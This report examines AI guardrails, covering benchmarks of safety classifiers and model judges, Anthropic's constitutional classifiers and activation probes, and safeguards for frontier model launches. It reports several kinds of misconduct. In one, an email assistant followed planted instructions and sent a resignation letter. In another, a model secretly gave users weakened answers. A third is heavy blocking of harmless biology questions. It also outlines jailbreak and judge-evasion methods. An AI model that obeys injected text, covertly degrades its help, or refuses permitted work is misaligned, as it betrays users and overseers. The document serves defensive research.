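They also found that models often answer requests that they would classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour differed from its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. A second copy of the model that only judges the request can therefore catch some of these failures.

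### Ordinary harmful content

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger comparison, gave a more mixed answer. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured their detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. The data include 1,400 requests, 1,300 requests paired with a model's reply, about 19,000 jailbreak prompts and 2,228 prompts for testing injection detectors. The study ran most specialised detectors only on the tests that matched their purpose.

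| Task | System | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Harmful replies | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
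| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

The best specialised detectors and the best general judges caught about 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, with no statistically significant difference between the two kinds. But the typical specialised detector was about five times faster than the typical general judge, or three times faster among systems that run on a supplier's servers. Newer detectors may be faster still. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision in its own test.

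A check by Qwen3Guard adds 0.19 seconds and one by gpt-oss-120b adds 0.72, a difference a customer would hardly notice in a chat reply. But an agent that waits for a check at each of 50 steps would lose about 10 seconds with Qwen3Guard and 36 with gpt-oss-120b.

Cost is a weaker argument for specialised detectors than it first appeared. In an earlier summary covering 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues said specialised detectors were about ten times cheaper than general models on this task, but in the revised paper they say that cost depends more on how the deployer runs the system. Qwen3Guard costs about $129 per million requests on a rented processor that handles them one at a time, twice the $64 that a hosting company charges for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard's cost falls to about $4 if the processor handles hundreds of requests together, but few deployers have that much traffic. Reserving the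 processor all month at the paper's hourly rate would cost about $1,700, regardless of the number of requests.

Qwen3Guard is also free to download, as are several of its closest rivals. Specialised detectors may therefore survive without earning much for guardrail vendors.

The false-positive rate of zero is also uncertain. It comes from 300 harmless requests, so it is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At $1 per false alarm, that rate would cost the shop $13,000 per million requests. If each failure cost $50 and only 1 request in 10,000 went wrong, the filter would then lose money.

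Some specialised detectors and some general models miss many harmful requests. Google's small ShieldGemma detector caught 18.3% of harmful requests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and the general model Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6%. A filter that does well overall can also do much worse on a particular kind of request. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1% overall but only 38% of requests involving scams and other manipulation, and GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% overall but 66.6% of requests about self-harm.

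### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

General models used as judges did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four datasets, and they wrongly flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged four out of five of these harmless requests.

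How much it matters that a detector flags harmless messages that look like jailbreaks depends on how often customers send them. The shop's customers rarely would. If 1 in 10,000 harmless messages to the shop looks like a jailbreak, a detector that flags half of them adds only 50 false alarms per million messages. A service for fiction writers would have far more, because its users often ask a model to play a role. A bigger concern for the shop is that Lakera Guard, on its default settings, flagged 20.3% of the plainly harmless requests in the content test.

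Neither the specialised detectors nor the general models handled every disguise. For one disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests, and the other two caught more but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

Lakera Guard and PIGuard beat every general judge on prompt injection by more than 20 percentage points. Much of that lead may arise because Waibl and colleagues asked the general judges whether a prompt was harmful. An injection may ask for something harmless that departs from the deployer's instructions, and a judge that correctly calls it harmless is scored as missing an attack.

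PIGuard's lead over GPT-5.2 also comes mostly from one of the two datasets, where PIGuard caught 85.2% of injections and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5%. On the other dataset, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%.

General models judge better when their instructions fit the task. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general model, with instructions written specifically about attacks. The model caught 86.8% of attacks, compared with 73.6% for the specialised gpt-oss-safeguard, but a larger share of its alarms were false. The researchers were testing their own method, so the result may overstate how well it works.

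Dedicated detectors may have had an advantage of their own, because the dataset that accounts for most of their lead has been public since 2023 and their developers could have trained on it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates 15 injection detectors for agents. It excludes two others because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation.

Simple classifiers may keep one advantage over general models, even as those models improve, because a general model used as a judge is itself open to prompt injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that a small general model missed 31% of direct injections, fewer than any of three specialised classifiers. But adding text aimed at the judge made it miss more attacks, while the two classifiers given the same text missed fewer.

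### What a newer judge adds

One way to test whether better models make better judges is to check if a newer or larger model catches more attacks than another model from the same company. Waibl and colleagues made this comparison on jailbreaks, using six pairs of related models.

| Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model | Change in detection rate | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
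| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% to 77.7% | 25.6% to 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 90.5% to 86.4% | 15.9% to 12.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | 89.1% to 81.5% | 17.9% to 7.6% |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 14B | 74.4% to 68.3% | 29.3% to 9.7% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral Large 3 | 68.3% to 68.2% | 9.7% to 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 67.3% to 88.2% | about 9% to 14.7% |

In five of the six pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, and in three of those it also caught clearly fewer attacks. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which caught far more attacks than gpt-oss-20b but raised more false alarms. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts. If gpt-oss-20b's written refusals count as alarms, the larger model's gain in detection shrinks to 11 percentage points and the difference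 in false alarms almost disappears.

A model may raise fewer true and false alarms because it has a higher threshold for flagging, not because it is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose the shop uses GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 to judge messages that look like jailbreaks, and each failure costs $50 while each false alarm costs $1. GPT-5.4 saves money on false alarms, but GPT-5.2 saves more overall once about 1 in 60 of those messages is harmful.

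Sonnet's progress looks more genuine, since its detection rate held steady while its false alarms fell by almost half. Many of the false alarms came from separate classifiers that Anthropic runs around the model. Without those classifiers, the false-positive rate still fell, from 14.2% for Sonnet 4.5 to 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern may not extend to ordinary harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and dedicated detectors on about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, most of which don't focus on disguised requests. GPT-5.4 mini missed 19.4% of harmful items and the older GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9%, but the newer model had a higher false-alarm rate (9.7% compared with 5.7%). Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% and Qwen2.5-7B missed 26.1%, and the larger model again raised slightly more false alarms. Two pairs are little evidence, but they are enough to make it unsafe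 to choose a filter by assuming that newer judges raise fewer false alarms.

Specialised detectors can also benefit from progress in general models, because many developers build them by further training a general model. *TRACE* (2026) found that within a family of detectors, a larger underlying model consistently improved detection. Detectors built on Qwen models generally did better than those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

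Specialised training can also improve detection a lot, though Mariaccia and colleagues were probably right that the underlying model matters. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by further training gpt-oss-20b. In BELLS-O, the safeguard model caught 89.0% of harmful requests, while the original caught 61.9% of those it did not refuse to classify.

### Why tests disagree

Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests in BELLS-O. In *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), the same detector missed an average of 46% of harmful items across 13 other datasets. IBM's Granite Guardian 2B missed 59% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49%. Several of the 13 datasets contain prompt injections or attempts to extract information, which a detector of harmful content may not recognise, and a company that relies on one filter for every threat would have the same problem.

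Hu found a similar problem when testing both kinds of model on the same items. The four dedicated detectors raised fewer false alarms than the mostly small general models, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better. But several missed more harm when it fell outside the categories their developers had documented.

False-positive rates vary just as much. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless requests in BELLS-O, which includes only clear-cut cases. In one test in *Exstill* (2026), detectors from the same two families flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items, while the paper's own new detector flagged 9.8%.

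A company's tests can favour its own detector without any cheating, because the company trains the detector on the problems it considers important and is likely to test it on the same kind of problem. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, one of the few earlier rankings to report speed as well as accuracy, comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products lead most of its categories.

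Scoring rules can also make a detector look better. Qwen3Guard can label a message as safe, unsafe or controversial. *Exstill* counts "controversial" as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better score, as Qwen3Guard's developers do. Anyone deploying the detector has to choose one setting before knowing which messages will arrive. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard's detection rate on requests is 94.9% when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.3% when it counts as safe.

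An independent benchmark can favour a system by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, a suspiciously high score. A related Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the researchers used another model to reword them, the score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely moved.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that general models used as judges can be sensitive to prompting and framing. In BELLS-O, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on harmful requests by 10 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.2's. Waibl and colleagues used the shortest prompt for every model, so their results understate how accurate Sonnet can be on harmful requests.

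The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, ran the attack tests only once, and tested single messages instead of whole conversations. They didn't test the strongest current general models as judges, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its own models, which other companies can't install in their products.

Good benchmark results can go out of date. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on ordinary requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of an update. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points, although the researchers had requested the same version of the model.

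### Testing on real traffic

None of these studies measured detectors on customers' real messages. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft explain that privacy rules and contracts often prevent staff from reading these messages. A company may therefore know how many messages its filter blocked but not how many it blocked correctly.

The proposed solution uses a general model to check the specialised detector. GPT-5.4 received a message, the detector's decision and ten labelled examples from other datasets, then predicted whether the decision was correct. It was right 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the detector. Assuming that the detector was always right would have been correct 58% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 identified 57% to 72% of the detectors' errors, but the results varied widely. For Qwen3Guard, it did better than assuming the detector was always right on only six of the 13 datasets.

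The shop could use a fast detector while customers wait and have a general judge review the log overnight, when a delay of a second per message doesn't matter. If the detector lets through 50 harmful requests in a million, a random 5% sample would contain only two or three of them. GPT-5.2 could review all one million requests for about $490 at the prices in BELLS-O.

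## Safeguards against users who seek dangerous help

Some users want a model's help to do serious harm, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Better models can recognise dangerous requests more often, but when they miss one, the help they give the user is more useful.

In the value formula, p is now the share of requests that the model would answer with dangerous help if there were no filter. L is the expected harm from that help, beyond what the person could have done with other tools. Suppose one request in 100,000 is for such help. An older model complies with one in ten of these requests, but its answers are hardly better than a web search, so L is only $100. A newer model complies with one in 100, but its answers could save a skilled attacker months of work, so L is $100,000. The filter has d = 0.95, f = 0.0005, b = $1 and k = $0.0001. All these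 figures are invented, and the amounts in the table are per million requests.

| Model | p | L | Losses avoided | Cost of false alarms | Running cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 in 1 million | $100 | $95 | $500 | $100 | −$505 |
| Newer | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $9,500 | $500 | $100 | +$8,900 |

The newer model gives dangerous help a tenth as often, yet it is the one that needs the filter.

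In practice, p may not fall much. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model handled prompts about prohibited uses about as well as earlier Claude models. But it scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic also judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons.

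An online shop that uses an AI model for its support chat has little reason to pay for a filter against this kind of misuse, because a weapon built with the chat's help would mostly hurt strangers. The lab that made the model has more reason to pay, because its model serves many deployers' customers and the lab would take much of the blame.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's main filters of this kind start from a constitution, which here means a written list of the content they should allow or block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate some samples into other languages and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also add harmless questions from a contractor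 to reduce false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on samples generated from a set of rules. The output classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers.

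Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that the model's own training did not stop, which is the detection rate used in the value formula. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

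People who could adapt their attacks did better than the fixed prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all dangerous questions in a subject. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

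### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers beat the 2025 design by exploiting each classifier's view of only half the conversation. Some scattered a dangerous request across innocent-looking text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to the output classifier.

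Such tricks often made the model worse at the task. On a test of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. A jailbreak that confuses the model is less useful to the attacker, so L is lower even when the jailbreak succeeds. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

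Anthropic's newer design has a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. Coded language is easier to spot next to the request that set up the code. The single classifier took about 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To reduce the computing cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size. It checks every exchange and passes on the roughly 10% that look suspicious. As in Anthropic's permission gate for coding agents, the first check can tolerate many false alarms because a flag only leads to a second check. OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first filter looks for high-risk subjects such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

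### Probes on the model's own activations

The version that Anthropic built for production replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a score, z. It then converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

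P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so the researchers trained the probe on the average score over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2. The 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.375, which gives about 20%.

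Harmful exchanges also usually begin harmlessly, but each training label covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training would lead the probe to associate innocent opening words with harm. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. On a set of past jailbreaks, a similar combination did better than either part alone. One reason is that the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

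The researchers paid people to try to make each version answer eight dangerous questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
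| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| With a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The version with the probe used about one-fortieth as much compute as the whole-exchange classifier alone. It flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

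The cost saving is clearer than the gain in protection. If the version with the probe were as easy to break as the 2025 design, it would still do this well by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the tests. Paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the version with the lightweight first classifier, but experts outside the paid programme found some using automated tools. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

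Probes are partly internal, because they read a model's activations. This report still counts them as external safeguards because they leave the model's weights unchanged, and developers can retrain them or switch them off separately. But a probe only works with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the lab needs a new one for each model. A guardrail vendor can't build a probe for a model whose activations the lab keeps private. The vendor can still offer classifiers that read text, but can't offer a probe as a first stage, which takes much less compute.

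### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic relied on classifiers to give the public a model that it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone without them. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A small number of vetted partners received the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.

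When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This fallback lowers the cost of each false alarm, b, because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. If b falls from $1 to 10 cents, the lab can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total cost. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model's help isn't dangerous too.

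Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions, which frustrated people with harmless questions about their health or coursework. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier.

One safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). AI researchers and developers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The company apologised the next day, and by 11 June it had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

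A false alarm does more harm when it is hidden from the user. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request or try another product, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it. The lab also receives fewer complaints, which makes it harder to learn how often the classifier is wrong.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

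Quartz reported that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the Amazon report, because a system can resist every universal jailbreak that testers try and still be vulnerable to narrower ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gap gave attackers nothing new, because every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In the formula, L was close to zero even though the safeguard had failed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes the argument easier to check.

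Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had therefore made the product worse for ordinary programmers in order to block help that, by its own account, much weaker models could provide.

### The safety margin

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to work, so it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin.

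Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones score at least 80. If the lab blocks everything above 70, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points can bring a dangerous request down to 60 and past the filter. If the lab blocks everything above 50, the filter still stops that request. The jailbreak can still get requests that originally scored between 50 and 70 past the filter, but those are probably harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users who make those same requests without a jailbreak.

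How wide the margin should be depends on L and b. Let q be the probability that a particular request is dangerous. Blocking it is worthwhile when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·b, so the lab should block any request for which q is above

q* = b / (L + b)

With b = $1 and L = $100, the lab should block requests that have more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a more capable model raises L to $100,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the lab will block many more harmless requests unless its classifier improves too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives the model's increased ability at cyberattacks as the reason for choosing a wider margin.

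For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

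### Reducing false alarms

In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new samples. Fable 5 could then help most people understand a lab result or a symptom. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

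Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the company gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones or let more of both through.

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards improved partly because the company changed what they block. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from letting the model look for vulnerabilities, although it still wasn't allowed to write exploits for them.

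The remaining safeguards noticeably lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. That gap of about 5 percentage points was larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. A programmer whose work often triggers the classifiers may therefore gain little from paying for the stronger model.

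### Access for verified users

A security professional and a criminal can type exactly the same request, so even a perfect reader of the text couldn't tell them apart. The difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic therefore offers Mythos to vetted organisations through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had recently expanded both programs when it released the two models in November. OpenAI announced a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

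Vetting lowers p, because fewer of the approved users are attackers. It also raises b, because each false alarm interrupts someone's professional work. Both changes justify a looser filter. But a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account can then use the model's full abilities with fewer checks, so the lab depends more on vetting and monitoring users well. The programmes also exclude many legitimate users. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it.

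Monitoring is harder when customers want privacy. *Behold Mythos!* reported that, for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. After customers complained, the company developed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This protects confidential data, but a company would often be investigating its own staff.

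### How long the protection holds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But the jailbreaks were taking longer to find. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That increase hinders a casual user much more than a well-funded group. The institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a lab can still change its safeguards at that stage.

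A safeguard can also lose value without anyone breaking it, if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much more they let an attacker do than other available tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could discover them. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated zero, whatever its other scores.

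The draft applies the scale to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated high if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. A jailbreak that reveals it today rates zero, because every scanner already detects it. Labs should therefore expect to remove some restrictions as other tools catch up and to add new ones as their own models improve. Anthropic, for example, removed a restriction when it let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities.

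### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, fallback and vetting all depend on the lab or its cloud partners running the model. If a lab publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without any of these safeguards. They can also train it further until it stops refusing. The lab can't see what they do, ban them or withdraw the copies they already have. A business that uses an open-weight model can add its own filter for customers, but someone who wants dangerous help will run the model without one.

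A lab can try to make the weights less dangerous, for instance by removing certain material from the training data. This changes the model, so it is not an external safeguard, and a determined user may be able to restore some of the knowledge with further training.

A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic warns that people who distil a model can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and that they often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began blocking one well-known technique for extracting the model's reasoning.

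Once an open-weight model can give the same dangerous help, blocking that help in a closed model prevents little harm. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could write the exploit demonstration in the Amazon case, and its developer, the Chinese lab Moonshot, had published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. For abilities that open-weight models will eventually match, a closed lab's classifiers can only delay misuse. The delay is most useful where defenders can act quickly. A software company may be able to fix a vulnerability within days of learning about it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

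## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in their data

A prompt injection targets somebody else's agent, so the attacker can't avoid its safeguards by choosing a different model, as someone seeking dangerous help can. Deployers have their own reasons to pay for these safeguards, because the losses from an attack fall on them or their users rather than on strangers. They can add the safeguards even around an open-weight model.

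### How an email can redirect an assistant

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of an assistant that could read a user's email and send messages. An automated attacker planted an email containing instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the assistant to draft an out-of-office reply, it came across the planted email, followed the instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting the reply.

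The assistant had permission to do everything it did, but it mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's because both reached the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the familiar comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because programmers can fix SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Training a language model to ignore instructions in emails, or marking the emails as data, only makes it less likely to follow those instructions. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

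An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim because, as Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries and the attacker sends it to a million people whose assistants read their email, it will hijack about 1,000 of those assistants.

### What the published rates count

Labs report how often a model follows a planted instruction, but they count this in several ways. The table compares two successive Claude models, using Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5. Each scenario is a task in which the attacker tries to cause a particular harm. Anthropic switched off its extra protections against injection for these tests.

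| Type of task | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Chance of success in 1 try | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Mixed | Chance of success within 15 tries | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding | Share of all tries that succeeded | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding | Scenarios broken within 200 tries | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Web browsing | Share of all tries that succeeded | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Web browsing | Scenarios broken within 10 tries | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

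On coding tasks, Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. Someone who can send an assistant one email can usually send 200, so a deployer needs to know how many attempts an attacker would get.

Repeated tries help attackers less than they would if the tries were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten tries and 99% in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A deployer whose product resembles the more vulnerable scenarios gets much less protection than the average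 suggests.

### Resistance across model generations

Claude models have become much more resistant to hidden instructions within a year. VentureBeat reported on tests in which Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen. The first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attack the success rate was 78.6%, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. In a similar test in September, only two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1.

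Progress elsewhere has been less steady. On the mixed tasks, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a larger version of the same benchmark in September, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published the comparisons, and other labs have published little that could confirm them. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported injection results for one kind of task and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models.

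A more capable model isn't always more resistant to hidden instructions. In the July browsing test, attacks succeeded on 29.7% of tries against Mythos 5 but 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for reporting such regressions with little emphasis under a reassuring headline, and noted comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Resistance seems to depend more on specific training than on general ability, so deployers can't assume an upgrade will improve it.

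A model's score can also get worse while the model stays the same. The share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark.

### Attackers that practise on the target

When Opus 5 came out, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a possible breakthrough. But according to Anthropic's September card, the testers developed the browsing attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. The result shows that old attacks stopped working, but it is weaker evidence of protection against attackers who adapt to the new model.

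For coding tasks, Gray Swan built a stronger automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic reports the results with and without its injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful tries without probes | Successful tries with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
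| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
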